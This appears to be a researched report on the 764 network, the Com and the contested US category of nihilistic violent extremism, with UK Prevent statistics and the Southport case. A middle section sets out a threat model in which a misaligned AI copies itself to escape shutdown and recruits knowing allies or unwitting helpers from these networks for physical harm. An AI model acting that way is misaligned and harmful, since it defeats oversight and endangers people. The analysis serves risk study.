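# Nihilistic violent extremism, 764 and the Com, and whether a manipulative AI could steer their members

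## What 764 and the Com are, and why AI researchers ask about them

764 is an online group whose members extort and abuse minors and glorify violence. A 15-year-old in Texas founded it around the end of 2020. It is part of the Com, short for "the Community", a loose international set of online groups engaged in cybercrime, extortion and offline violence. Since 2025, US law enforcement has used the term "nihilistic violent extremism" (NVE) for crime that it attributes mainly to hatred of society and a wish to see it collapse. It has applied the term mostly to 764 and similar groups.

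Members of these groups are mostly young and mostly meet online. Some have hurt themselves or other people because someone they knew only through a screen wanted them to. This interests AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, because an AI with hostile aims would also have to reach people through a screen. People who already want destruction look like candidates to help it. Judging that idea takes some knowledge of the networks, which press reports and even court papers often treat as one.

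### The three branches of the Com

In a public notice, the FBI (2025) described the Com as a mainly English-speaking, international set of interconnected networks with thousands of current or recent members, many of them minors. According to the FBI, their motives vary and include money, retaliation, ideology, sexual gratification and notoriety. It sorts the activity into three subsets called Hacker Com, In Real Life (IRL) Com and Extortion Com.

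Hacker Com is the oldest branch. *Understanding the Relationship Between 764 And The Com Network* (Argentino and Smith, 2025) traces the Com to a cluster of servers and chat channels where people traded techniques for fraud, computer intrusion and SIM swapping (moving a victim's phone number to a SIM card the thief controls). Participants wanted money, but they also documented their crimes and bragged about them to gain status. The targets have since grown larger. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Exposes The Com's Criminal Activities and Involvement of Minors* connects many of these hackers to ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The branch includes Scattered Spider, a hacking group linked to the 2025 data breaches at the British retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, according to The Week's *The Com network and rise of nihilistic terrorism*. CyberScoop's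 report on an FBI notice describes hackers also robbing one another, using their usual methods in rivalries that are often over cryptocurrency.

IRL Com came out of the same SIM-swapping scene. Rivals published each other's private details (doxing) or made false emergency calls to send armed police to someone's door (swatting), and some later hired people to carry out attacks in person. Argentino and Smith write that this grew into a trade in violence, with jobs ranging from throwing a brick through a window to arson. Infosecurity Magazine also reports kidnappings, shootings and armed robberies, which sellers advertise with price lists.

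Extortion Com, the branch of the Com that includes 764, preys on minors, especially girls. Offenders use false friendship, threats and blackmail to make victims produce sexual images, injure themselves or harm others. Krebs on Security's *The Dark Nexus Between Harm Groups and The Com* (2024) cites a Royal Canadian Mounted Police warning that these offenders practise sextortion, or blackmail with sexual images, for control rather than money or sexual gratification, and use it to get more violent material from the victim. This distinction probably does not hold across the Com, since the FBI includes sexual gratification among the motives it sees there, but it fits a recurring pattern in the 764 cases, in which offenders want to show the harm itself to others.

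People move between the branches easily. The FBI says that members often commit crimes in more than one subset and keep up contacts in several at once, in case someone's skills prove useful. Swatting is often a newcomer's first step into the Com, and thieves also use it as a distraction while they steal cryptocurrency. *764* (2025), an explainer from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank on extremism, describes two people in the 764 network who hired others from the Com between 2023 and 2024 to firebomb and shoot at their victims' homes in Pennsylvania. Because they could hire attackers through the Com, the extorters did not need to be violent themselves or live near their victims.

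### Why the Com, 764 and NVE are not the same thing

Argentino and Smith compare the Com to the National Hockey League. Its branches are the divisions, and 764 is one team, the most famous and the one with the most members under arrest. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because a Com member can belong to several groups at once and even run a few of them. *764 and The Com* (Daviess, 2026), a guide for parents and schools from the research organisation CNA, borrows the same comparison and calls 764 "one small piece" of the Com. Confusing the two matters in practice because a parent whose child has become involved with SIM swappers faces a different danger from one whose child is talking to an extortion group.

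The name "764" is confusing partly because it has both a narrow and a broad meaning. ISD notes that researchers, journalists and police commonly use it for the whole family of sextortion groups, but that some people in those groups go by the name of their own subgroup and do not consider themselves members of 764.

Unlike the other terms, NVE describes a motive. A teenager in the Com can steal cryptocurrency for the money without being involved in 764 or wishing to harm society, and someone who has never joined a Com chat could, in principle, fit the NVE label. Even within 764, the label fits only some members. Daviess writes that some appear to want harm for its own sake or the destruction of modern society, but that others entered as victims of extortion, or came for power, out of sadism or out of loneliness. Many want clout, the standing that members earn by showing evidence of harm they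 have done. The size of these networks is therefore a poor measure of how many people in them want society to fall. That number must be smaller, and nobody has published a reliable count of it.

### Bradley Cadenhead and the founding of 764

The founder, Bradley Cadenhead, lived in Stephenville, Texas, and named the group after his ZIP code. Sources disagree on whether it began in 2020 or 2021. In *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a sworn affidavit against two later leaders, FBI agent Andrew Rust puts the start in "late 2020 or early 2021".

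Before 764, two groups called Greggy's Cult and CVLT (pronounced "cult") were already blackmailing minors into hurting themselves. Cadenhead's defence lawyer said he had passed through both. Argentino and Smith use court records to describe how the two groups influenced 764. At first, 764 had a rule against sharing material that showed the abuse of children or animals. Then Cadenhead began associating with members of Greggy's Cult, which had drawn press coverage for forcing people to injure themselves on camera. He said he wanted more attention and tried to copy the group's tactics. He began extorting people and promoting child sexual abuse material. If his account is right, competition for notoriety was enough to turn 764 into what it later became, without any doctrine.

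The police case began when the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house for reports of child exploitation, passed tips about Cadenhead's online behaviour to the Stephenville police. Officers searched his home, seized a laptop and arrested him in August 2021, when he was 16. *Erath County teenager sentenced to 80 years for possession of child pornography*, by the local journalist Sara Vanden Berge (2023), reports that a court certified him to stand trial as an adult and that he pleaded guilty to nine counts of possessing or promoting child pornography. In May 2023, when he was 17, a judge sentenced him to 80 years in prison.

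Readers wanted to know why the sentence was longer than some murderers get. For a second article, *Wondering about that 80-year sentence given to an Erath County teen?* (2023), Vanden Berge asked Lieutenant Jeremy Lanier, the police officer on the case, and Jett Smith, the prosecutor. Lanier told her that the images were probably the least serious part of the case, and said, "His whole thing is about online manipulation." Smith said that Cadenhead called himself a cult leader and encouraged others to extort and dox people. He also said the evidence at the punishment hearing showed Cadenhead using abuse images to coerce people into mutilating themselves and harming animals.

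The convictions cover only the images. The judge heard evidence at sentencing that Cadenhead had made strangers hurt themselves, but no jury weighed it because he had pleaded guilty. That evidence still seems to have been the main reason for the length of the sentence. It also makes the case relevant to AI, because it shows that a boy in a bedroom, with little money and no physical presence in his victims' lives, got people to do serious harm.

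Cadenhead's lawyers have failed to shorten his sentence. According to Johnston's *Bradley Cadenhead*, his direct appeal ended in November 2023, the highest Texas criminal court refused a further challenge in February 2025, and a federal judge in Fort Worth refused the last one on 17 February 2026. In the federal case, according to Tampa Free Press' *Court Slams Door On Texas '764' Ring Leader Bradley Cadenhead's Bid*, Cadenhead argued that his trial lawyer had pressed him to plead guilty without a proper psychological evaluation, and that testimony from a forensic psychologist might have brought a lighter sentence. The judge answered that the defence had considered experts and chosen to call Cadenhead's own counsellor, who testified that he was not a danger to himself or others. The judge held that this was a strategic choice, not incompetence.

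### How the name spread

The group continued after its founder's arrest in August 2021. The Rust affidavit alleges that Prasan Nepal, who was there from the beginning, then took over, and that he and another man, Leonidas Varagiannis, later ran an invitation-only inner circle on an encrypted messaging service. They allegedly decided who could join and required applicants to supply material showing abuse or violence. On 8 October 2026 Nepal, then 21, pleaded guilty in Washington to conspiracy to sexually exploit a child, an offence that carries 15 to 30 years, according to IANS's *US extremist network leader pleads guilty*. That article gives his sentencing date as March 2027, while The Pulse of NH's *Leader of extremist '764' network pleads guilty to sexually exploiting children* (2026) gives it as May 2027. Varagiannis is in prison in Greece, awaiting trial there on related charges.

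764 broke up for a time in 2022 after its leaders quarrelled with other members, and those who left set up their own groups, including Harm Nation and Leak Society. Another offshoot, No Lives Matter, turned towards offline violence. It announced in May 2024 that it no longer had ties to 764, but ISD analysts continued to see the same people in both groups' channels. By September 2024, Krebs on Security had named fifteen other large groups of this kind, including 8884, many of them known only by a number. In July 2026 a federal court in Texas sentenced an 8884 administrator, aged 19, to 40 years for racketeering and child sexual exploitation. FOX 26 Houston's *19-year-old online extremist group leader sentenced in Texas to 40 years* (2026) describes 8884 as a network tied to 764.

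Analysts often cannot tell whether a new name refers to a new group, an ally or an old group that has changed its name. Investigators and researchers also interpret the changes differently. Rust alleges that the core members, methods and goals stay the same while names and channels change. Daviess describes a much looser network of cells that mostly work on their own and adopt the brand, look and tactics without belonging to any formal organisation. Each description probably fits a different part of the network. The inner circle that Nepal helped to run had gatekeepers and rules. Outside it, a teenager can call himself 764 without anyone's permission and may never have spoken to anyone who knew Cadenhead.

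The network has no headquarters, so no person or AI could steer all its members by taking one over. But it also has no authority that could expose a newcomer as an impostor.

### An AI that needs human hands

An AI system with goals hostile to people could write messages and perhaps move money, but it would need a person to carry out most physical acts. AI researchers worry that it might look for that person among those who already want to see things destroyed.

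A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. For example, an AI agent assigned to look after a company's servers would be misaligned if it began hiding copies of itself on outside machines so that no one could switch it off. Most misalignment is far milder and involves no hostility to anyone. The question here concerns the severe kind, in which the unintended goal would lead the system to harm people or escape their control.

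A hostile AI could get human help from knowing allies or unwitting helpers. A knowing ally is aware that he is helping an AI and knows what it wants. For example, a man might learn that the account he has been talking to is an AI trying to get away from its developer, like the idea of what might follow, and rent a server for it. An unwitting helper carries out a task for an AI without knowing who or what he is working for. For example, a courier might be paid to deliver a parcel for what he believes is a small firm.

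A knowing ally has to share the AI's aim, or at least welcome the result, so the chance of finding one depends mainly on how many people in these networks truly want collapse and how many want clout. Motive hardly matters for an unwitting helper. It matters more that the Com already has a market where anonymous customers order violence, and groups whose members obey people they have never seen.

As of October 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a misaligned AI recruiting anyone from 764, the Com or a similar network. This is stronger evidence that no one has knowingly helped such an AI than that no one has helped one unwittingly. Someone who knew could confess or boast about it, and people in these groups do boast. An unwitting helper would have nothing to report, and an investigator reading his messages might see only another screen name. For now, any estimate of the risk has to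 rely on indirect evidence about how people in these networks direct one another and how much chatbots can influence the people who talk to them.

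## The FBI's category and the dispute over it

The FBI defines nihilistic violent extremists as people who commit crimes "in furtherance of political, social, or religious goals" that come mainly from "a hatred of society at large and a desire to bring about its collapse". They try to cause that collapse by spreading chaos, destruction and instability.

The US government treats nihilistic violent extremists (NVEs) as a subset of domestic violent extremists. Clifford (2026), in *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing*, quotes the official definition of the larger group: people based mainly in the United States who use unlawful force to further political or social goals, without direction or inspiration from a foreign group or power. The NVE definition probably mentions goals because of this requirement. FBI agents were describing offenders who often seemed to have no cause, but someone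 with no political or social goal would not count as a domestic violent extremist. Much of the criticism of the term concerns the clause about goals.

### How the term spread

*Why Meaningless Matters to the FBI*, an issue of the court-records newsletter Court Watch, found that a federal prosecutor used the term nihilistic violent extremism on 12 March 2025, in a sentencing memo for a Florida child exploitation case whose defendant allegedly belonged to 764. Accounts of the term often begin five days later, when an FBI agent used it in a warrant to search the devices of Nikita Casap, a 17-year-old in Wisconsin whom investigators accused of killing his mother and stepfather.

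The two cases had little in common. According to Sherman (2025), a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, investigators in Wisconsin tied the killings to a larger plot to assassinate President Trump and start a revolution. The investigators quoted a document on Casap's phone about saving "the white race" from politicians under Jewish control. Within a week, federal officials had used the same term for a man awaiting sentencing over child abuse material and a teenager with an apparently neo-Nazi plan.

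Officials soon used the term more widely. In April 2025 the Justice Department called 764 an NVE network when it announced the arrests of Nepal and Varagiannis, and said the network's goals included the downfall of the US government. Several weeks later the FBI applied the term to a 14-year-old in Oregon whom it suspected of planning an attack on a shopping mall. It also described the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, as nihilistic.

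The category has since narrowed somewhat. In *I'm angry that I exist*, a podcast on the category (Beck, Hughes and Ware, 2026), the terrorism researcher Seamus Hughes said that officials had sometimes used it for people who set fire to Tesla dealerships in protest at Elon Musk. He thought that by March 2026 it mostly referred to 764, the Com and the "true crime community", an online subculture whose members admire mass killers and sometimes copy them.

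Some critics suspect that the category is politically motivated. Ken Klippenstein, the journalist who first reported the term, claimed that the Trump administration had invented it to draw attention away from white supremacists and anti-government extremists. In Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism*, extremism researcher Jacob Ware called the criticism overstated because officials had worried about such cases for years. In 2021, for example, then FBI director Christopher Wray told Congress about attackers who cared more about violence than about ideology. But Ware agreed that the Justice Department seemed to have overlooked Casap's white supremacy. Hughes also attributed some of the new cases to the administration's reluctance to say "domestic terrorism". The evidence is consistent with the term being both needed and politically convenient.

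### What the official numbers count

In September 2025, FBI director Kash Patel told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bureau had 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations, "a large chunk of which" concerned NVE. The 1,700 covers all domestic terrorism, though people sometimes repeat it as the number of NVE cases. Patel did not say how large the chunk was. Phillips (2025), in *FBI's Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated*, reported that he also spoke of a 300% increase in cases opened compared with the same point a year earlier. Klippenstein, in *Pre-Teen Terrorists*, interprets that increase as also covering domestic terrorism as a whole.

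The smaller figures are harder to interpret because officials and reporters use them to count different things. Cengiz, in *Frontline Watch*, reports that Patel cited over 250 active investigations of 764-related activity in September 2025. *A Terrorism of Vengeance* (Ware, 2025) gives 250 as the number of open investigations into NVE in general. The figure of over 350 dates from December 2025. *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), from the US counterterrorism research centre NCITE, uses it for investigations connected to 764 and other NVE groups. The Washington Examiner's *FBI ‘hunting’ more than 350 people in ‘764’ crime network targeting children* uses it for people under investigation. The Washington Times (2026) did the same in February and added that all 56 FBI field offices were involved.

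Hughes put the count at about 425 investigations in March 2026. Later that year, the FBI's Dallas office gave a figure of more than 450. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported this as the number of people, while Alvarez's *The Void That Recruits* reported it as the number of investigations. The two are not interchangeable, because one investigation can have several suspects.

In November 2026, FBI deputy director Christopher Raia told a House committee that the bureau had more than 1,474 pending NVE cases, far more than officials had cited before. IANS's *US* (2026) reports that cases had risen by about 85% that year. If the percentage refers to pending cases, there were about 800 at the start of 2026, more than twice the 350 that officials were citing that winter. The most likely explanation is that the earlier figures covered mainly 764 and groups close to it, while Raia counted the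 whole category. Comparing 1,474 directly with the earlier 350 and 450 would therefore exaggerate the growth.

The best-known figure for arrests is a 490% rise in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). The FBI gave this figure to The Daily Wire for *FBI Sees Dramatic Increase In Arrests Of ‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’*, and said it covered state, federal and foreign arrests that resulted directly from FBI work. Patel later described them only as "FBI arrests". In the same remarks, transcribed in Gigafact's *Kash Patel*, he said 764-related arrests had risen by just over 30%.

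If most NVE arrests involve 764, as the Daily Wire reported, the two percentages are hard to reconcile, although they may cover different periods. Relabelling could account for part of the gap. The category did not exist in fiscal 2024, so someone had to decide afterwards which of that year's arrests to include. Including only a few would have made the percentage increase look very large. Neither Patel nor the Daily Wire gave the number of arrests in either year.

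All these figures measure police activity, which can grow because there are more offenders, because the FBI has assigned more agents, or because it has changed how it labels cases. They are also weak evidence of motive, since the FBI's Boston office cautioned in February 2026 that not everyone in these networks is motivated by nihilism.

### Can a nihilist have political goals?

Clifford, an analyst at the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, wants the government to drop the term because he considers "nihilistic violent extremist" a contradiction. Nihilism ordinarily means the belief that existence has no purpose, meaning or values, but he argues that anyone who uses violence for a political goal must believe that some change is possible and worth having, and therefore holds values. He also rejects the usual historical example, arguing that the Russian revolutionaries who killed Tsar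 Alexander II in 1881 were anarchists whom opponents of the nihilist movement had mislabelled as nihilists.

The logic is sound, but it is a stronger objection to the name than to the category. If the FBI wrote "misanthropic" instead of "nihilistic", the contradiction would disappear and agents could still investigate the same people.

Clifford's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that the FBI has grouped offenders together because they use the same online spaces, even though they want different things. Most studies of 764 find that its members want status, sexual gratification or violence itself, and he sees little evidence of a political cause. No Lives Matter, by contrast, broke with 764 because it thought the group was too interested in Satanism and paedophilia and not committed enough to neo-Nazi accelerationism, the doctrine that violence should hasten society's collapse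 so that a white supremacist order can follow. Clifford would classify No Lives Matter as racially motivated extremism and would not classify 764 as extremism at all. He thinks treating sextortion as terrorism is a bad way to handle it and takes analysts away from other threats.

Steven Rai and Cody Zoschak of ISD make a milder criticism in Just Security's *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*. They think nihilistic violence is real and serious. By their count, nihilistic subcultures had links to at least eight incidents of mass violence in the United States in 2024, which killed twice as many people as attacks by ideological extremists did. They object to the FBI's definition because it requires a political, social or religious goal, which these attackers lack. It also refers to hatred of society, which white supremacists and jihadists also feel, and requires a wish for collapse,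 which many ideological movements share. As a result, the definition could include almost any extremist but leave out a school shooter who only wanted fame.

Ware takes nearly the opposite view and would use the category more broadly. He groups NVE with school shootings and attacks by incels, men who build an ideology of hatred around their lack of sexual relationships. He points to four similarities: the attackers are often very young, mix incompatible beliefs, show signs of mental illness or suicidal intent, and choose schools as targets. Police and the public have tended to dismiss such attacks as meaningless. He argues that naming them lets the authorities treat them as a continuing threat, and that suicide prevention might stop some of them because some attackers are suicidal. But he accepts that violence with such personal motives may not be terrorism, and he has warned that prosecutors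 could use the term to hide white supremacy.

Ware and the ISD analysts disagree most clearly about the Palm Springs clinic bombing, which Ware calls perhaps the purest nihilistic attack so far. Rai and Zoschak say that the bomber held a definite moral doctrine, efilism, whose followers reject human reproduction. In posts that he apparently wrote, he called nihilists "sociopathic". Their view is stronger than Ware's, because the bomber chose a target that matched his beliefs and thought the attack would prevent suffering. The distinction matters for AI because a man who thinks people should stop being born has a much clearer reason to knowingly help a hostile AI than a teenager who wants to impress a chat group.

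Some researchers have tried to define NVE without any political goal. One such definition, which its proponents tested against arrests across the Com, has six elements:

- The person takes an active part in a particular set of online subcultures that celebrate violence.
- He earns status and belonging by causing harm or circulating evidence of it.
- His behaviour reflects hatred of people, a belief that nothing matters and anomie, a sense that shared norms have broken down.
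- Several kinds of harm occur together, especially the sadistic exploitation of victims online.
- Ideology is secondary, and serves mostly as decoration or as an excuse.
- The violence has no coherent end state, meaning no planned order that is supposed to follow it.

The last element separates someone who wants destruction for its own sake from an accelerationist, who wants collapse so that something new can follow. The same researchers concluded that neither membership of 764 nor an arrest for a Com crime is enough to meet the definition.

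Joe Ondrak and Laura Vitelli prefer the name "participatory memetic violent extremism". "Memetic" refers to behaviour that spreads by imitation, as internet memes do. In their account, an attacker uses violence as a symbol of belonging to a group that prizes it, rather than to pursue a clear strategic or political goal. Because anyone can copy the symbols, someone with no previous contact with the group can attack in its style, and the group can adopt him afterwards. The term describes how attackers use violence to communicate, so it depends less on what they privately feel about society.

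### The definitions applied to three cases

The first case is Cadenhead, the 764 extorter. The second is a 14-year-old boy with ties to No Lives Matter who stabbed an elderly man in Stockholm in September 2024 and livestreamed it. In April 2025 a Swedish court found that he had committed attempted murder, though he was too young to face ordinary prosecution. The third is the attack on the Islamic Center of San Diego on 18 May 2026. Not every account discusses these cases, so some entries in the table below are inferred from an account's terms.

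| Account | 764 extorter | No Lives Matter attacker | San Diego attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI definition | Not as worded | Fits the group, perhaps not the boy | Fits on a loose reading |
| Clifford | Crime without extremism | Neo-Nazi group, boy's motive uncertain | Neo-Nazi accelerationism |
| Just Security | Nihilistic violence | Probably nihilistic violence | Ideological violence |
| Ware | NVE | NVE | Probably racially motivated extremism |
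| Six elements | NVE | NVE | Not NVE |
| Ondrak and Vitelli | Partly fits | Fits well | Fits in style only |

Cadenhead founded the group to which the FBI most often applies the term, but he is hard to fit into its category. He pursued notoriety and control over people, which are not political, social or religious goals unless those words lose most of their meaning. Hughes argues that 764 fits the category because overthrowing society is itself political and because the group has ranks and entry requirements much like a terrorist group's. That might describe a member who really wants society overthrown, but there is no sign that Cadenhead's extortion served such an aim. The six elements fit him much better because they treat status as the motive. Ondrak and Vitelli's account explains why he had victims mark themselves with the group's name, but it explains less about his blackmail for money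 or private gratification.

In the Stockholm case, the group and the attacker seem to have had different motives. Clifford's description of No Lives Matter as a neo-Nazi organisation is reasonable based on its manifestos. But the boy said that the network was one of the few places where he had felt he belonged, and that an older member had blackmailed him into the attack. Clifford says that analysts should examine individual motives as well as groups, and judged by his own motives, the boy does not seem much like a committed racist. Ondrak and Vitelli's account fits this case well, since the boy attacked a stranger in front of an audience whose acceptance he wanted. However, none of the definitions accounts for coercion well. If blackmail was the main reason for the attack, the boy's own view of society may have had little to do with it.

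The San Diego attack is the clearest of the three. CBS News described the attackers as having an NVE motive, but Clifford examined the 75-page manifesto they purportedly wrote and found a different motive. The word "nihilism" appears in it once, for something in modern society that the writers wanted to fight. Both call themselves neo-Nazi accelerationists, and they name their group after an earlier one. If the manifesto is genuine, they wanted collapse for the sake of a racial cause, so the attack doesn't meet the tests that ideology be secondary and that the attackers have no coherent end state in mind. The FBI's definition could still cover the attack, because the attackers had political goals and apparently wanted society to collapse. Only the word "primarily" could exclude them, and only if an investigator decided that racism mattered more to them than hatred of society. Rai and Zoschak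 had warned of this kind of confusion almost a year earlier.

The six elements separate these cases best, but they are also the hardest to apply. An agent who has only a suspect's screen name and a few threatening messages usually cannot tell whether the suspect has a coherent goal. The FBI's broader definition lets an investigation begin before anyone knows this, which may be its main practical advantage.

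### Terrorist listings

Canada listed 764 as a terrorist entity under its Criminal Code in December 2025, the first country to do so, according to NCITE. In the same month, New Zealand designated the Order of Nine Angles, an occult neo-Nazi movement. It treated 764 as one of the movement's local cells, so summaries that say both countries "listed 764" are imprecise.

To list the groups, both governments had to conclude that the groups met a legal definition of terrorism, which requires a political, religious or ideological motive. That conclusion contradicts Clifford, and New Zealand's reasoning also conflicts with the view that 764 borrows occult and Nazi symbols mainly to shock people. A listing is a judgement about an organisation, made for legal purposes. It gives the police more powers against anyone who takes part, but it does not establish that a particular member believes in anything.

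The United States had not followed with its own terrorist designation by August 2026, when Alvarez noted that the FBI treats 764 as a "tier one" priority. US law provides a formal list for foreign terrorist organisations but not for domestic ones, and 764 began in Texas. NCITE says that the lack of a designation limits the charges prosecutors can bring. They have mostly relied on child exploitation laws, though the Daily Wire describes an Arizona case in which they also accused an alleged 764 affiliate of conspiring to provide material support to terrorists. A summary on Just Security's topic page *Nihilistic Violent Extremism* explains that one material support statute does not require proof that a defendant belonged to a group. Prosecutors can therefore bring a terrorism charge against someone in 764 without a designation or first settling whether 764 is a terrorist organisation.

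## Counterterrorism categories for people without a fixed ideology

British officials were classifying people with no clear ideology years before the FBI began using the NVE label. They did this mainly through Prevent, a government programme that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists. Teachers, doctors, police officers and relatives can refer someone who worries them. Specialist police officers assess each referral and send the more serious cases to a Channel panel, a local group that includes police, council and health staff. If the panel adopts a case, it can offer mentoring or other support. The person can refuse this support, or a parent can if the person is under 18.

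Each referral has a "type of concern", such as Islamist or extreme right-wing. The person making the referral supplies it, and officers can change it if they learn more.

### Four situations under one label

By the late 2010s the Home Office, the ministry responsible for Prevent, had a category for people who fitted none of the usual types: mixed, unclear or unstable ideology. The label covered at least four situations:

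- Someone blends several causes. For example, a man might admire both jihadists and neo-Nazis because both hate Jews.
- Someone switches quickly between causes, such as a teenager who posts far-right material in spring and Islamist material by autumn.
- Someone has a vague grievance. He is furious with "the system" but cannot say who is to blame or what should change.
- Someone is interested only in violence. He might collect footage of school shootings without caring what the killers believed.

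A mentor who argues well about doctrine might help a man who admires both jihadists and neo-Nazis, but would have little to discuss with a boy who collects footage.

American officials have used a looser image. In testimony to Congress in 2020, then FBI director Wray spoke of a "salad bar of ideologies" from which people take a little of each. The image suits someone who blends causes or keeps changing them, but not someone who has no ideology.

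In 2023 the terrorism researcher Daveed Gartenstein-Ross and three colleagues proposed a more careful typology called composite violent extremism. In ambiguous cases, a person shows signs of extremism but analysts can't identify a main ideology. Mixed cases involve several ideologies that do not form a whole, while in fused cases someone has combined them into a single outlook. In convergent cases, people with different ideologies come together over a shared enemy or grievance. The difference between mixed and fused beliefs matters for this report because someone with a fused outlook may have a goal definite enough to recognise an ally in pursuing it. But the typology describes violent extremists, so it has no obvious place for a 13-year-old who has only watched videos, even though Prevent has to categorise him once his teacher has referred him.

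The Home Office later divided its broad category, separating people with conflicted beliefs from those with no ideology. It revised the list again for referrals from April 2024. People with several ideologies and no dominant one now have their own category, as do people with a "fascination with extreme violence or mass casualty attacks". Two more categories cover people with no ideology, depending on whether they show some other sign of being susceptible to radicalisation. No category specifically covers rapid switching between ideologies or a vague grievance, so how these cases are classified probably depends on who fills in the form.

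### Who gets referred and whom the panels adopt

The UK's Prevent programme received 10,293 referrals in the year to September 2025, the latest year with figures, according to The National's *Record rise in people referred to UK's Prevent deradicalisation programme* (2026). That was up 39% from the year before and the highest on record. Channel panels discussed 2,159 cases and adopted 1,810, according to ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025*.

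Sky News' *Record number of referrals to counter-terror programme as cases surge* (2026) reported that people with no identified ideology made up 56% of referrals but only 23% of adopted cases. The 56% excludes people fascinated by violence, who accounted for another 818 referrals, or 8%. STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* gives that figure and also reports 353 referrals for multiple ideologies. Extreme right-wing concerns accounted for a fifth of referrals but 42% of adopted cases.

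A fuller breakdown is available for the year to March 2025, from the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025):

| Type of concern | Referrals | Adopted by Channel | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme right-wing | 1,798 | 612 | 34% |
| Islamist | 870 | 226 | 26% |
| Fascination with extreme violence | 469 | 126 | 27% |
| Multiple ideologies, none dominant | 424 | 104 | 25% |
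| No ideology, other susceptibility | 1,908 | 198 | 10% |
| No ideology identified | 3,009 | 132 | 4% |

Panels adopted people fascinated by violence about as often as suspected Islamists. If the last four rows were still a single category, its adoption rate would be about 10%, even though the rates for the separate rows range from 4% to 27%. The broad label was therefore a poor guide to risk, because most people in it had little that worried the police, while a minority worried them about as much as people with a recognised cause did.

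None of these categories records a wish for society to collapse, which is central to the FBI's label. The figures therefore cannot show how many people in Britain would welcome collapse or help someone else bring it about.

Until 2024 the Home Office counted a case as adopted once the person had agreed to support, but it now counts the panel's decision, which comes earlier. This is the main reason the share of referrals adopted appeared to jump from 7% to 17% in the year to March 2025. Only 767 people are recorded as having agreed to support that year, about 9% of referrals, the same as the average for the previous nine years.

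### The Southport attacker's three referrals

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, north-west England, and tried to kill eight other children and two adults. Schools had referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021. According to The Political Quarterly, the first referral came after he admitted taking a knife to his former school many times, intending to stab someone. He had also shown an interest in terrorist attacks and school shootings. The police closed the case each time without sending it to a Channel panel.

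The stated reason was the missing ideology. *Prevent Learning Review*, by Prevent Watch, a group that campaigns against the programme, quotes the assessors' judgement as "vulnerability present but no ideology". Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood told Parliament in April 2026, in her statement *The Southport Inquiry*, that this went against the guidance at the time, which did not require a fixed ideology. But she added that the thresholds were unclear and officers applied the guidance inconsistently.

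The Southport Inquiry (2026), chaired by Sir Adrian Fulford, found that all three referrals should have gone to a panel. Fulford concluded that uncertainty about people without an ideology was "a significant factor", but that refusing the first referral was still "simply the wrong decision" (Newswav, *Southport killer's parents 'bear considerable blame' for 'preventable' attack, damning report finds*).

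The boy's lack of an ideology probably explains the first refusal better than the later two. According to the Southport Inquiry, Prevent officers recognised in 2019 that he was a danger to others, but were unwilling or unable to adapt their system to deal with him. When the second and third referrals came, they did not see the danger at all. Mahmood said that officers had considered each referral separately when they should have seen a growing risk. A clearer rule about ideology might have got him to a panel in 2019, but it would not have made officers read his earlier file when the later referrals came.

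Prevent's refusals also affected other agencies. In December 2019, a Lancashire police team believed that Prevent would take the lead once it received a referral. When Prevent declined the case, no other agency accepted responsibility for the danger he posed to the public. Child protection services focused mainly on harm to him, and the formal arrangements for monitoring dangerous offenders were never likely to include a child with his record. Fulford considered this habit of passing on the risk to be the most important finding of the inquiry's first phase.

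It is harder to know whether Channel would have stopped him. Participation is voluntary, and in the year to March 2025 consent to support was not given in 45% of adopted cases with a recorded answer. Channel would have needed permission from his parents, who did not cooperate with the authorities. But the police can keep managing a case after a refusal, so if a panel had adopted his case, someone might at least have remained responsible for watching him. Prevent Watch disputes that missing out on Channel ended the opportunity for counterterrorism oversight, because counterterrorism police had already taken part in his assessment. This argument is weak because the police closed the case at the end of that assessment.

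### Changes in Prevent and proposals for new law

Since the Southport attack, the government has reviewed the thresholds for Prevent and issued new guidance. Officers now use a new assessment framework, with compulsory training, and a senior officer must approve closing repeat referrals. The approval rule most directly addresses the later failures in the Southport case, because someone must now look at the whole history.

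The law has a similar gap. A person who prepares a terrorist attack commits an offence even if he is alone and has not yet attempted it. Mahmood told Parliament that no equivalent crime exists for someone planning an attack without an ideology. This was slightly too broad, because two people who plan a murder together can face a conspiracy charge whatever their motive. The gap mainly concerns a lone planner whose preparations do not yet amount to an attempt. Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, recommended a new offence to cover it, and in April 2026 Mahmood promised to introduce one "as soon as parliamentary time allows". She also promised legislation against the spread of extremely violent content online.

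An offence of this kind would remove the need to prove an ideological cause in court, but Channel panels would still have to decide which teenagers to accept. In November 2026 the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reported that the Home Office and counterterrorism police still disagreed about when someone fascinated by violence should qualify for Channel. Its *Stronger Home Office oversight needed as Prevent referrals hit record high* urged them to settle the matter. Its full report, *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026), warned that panels were discussing more borderline cases, which made different areas more likely to treat similar people differently. More than two years after the Southport attack, a panel's decision about a boy like the attacker could still depend partly on where he lives.

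Some critics think these cases should not be in Prevent at all. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, cites a finding by Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that the programme was "becoming saturated with non-ideological cases". The committee thought that health services, schools or community groups could help many of these people better. The adoption figures support the committee's view for most people with no identified ideology, whom the police already turn away in large numbers, but much less for people fascinated by violence.

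It is also unclear whether those other services can take on the work. *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026), by the Children's Commissioner for England, reports that at least 65% of the referrals from schools and colleges went back to education settings when the police closed them.

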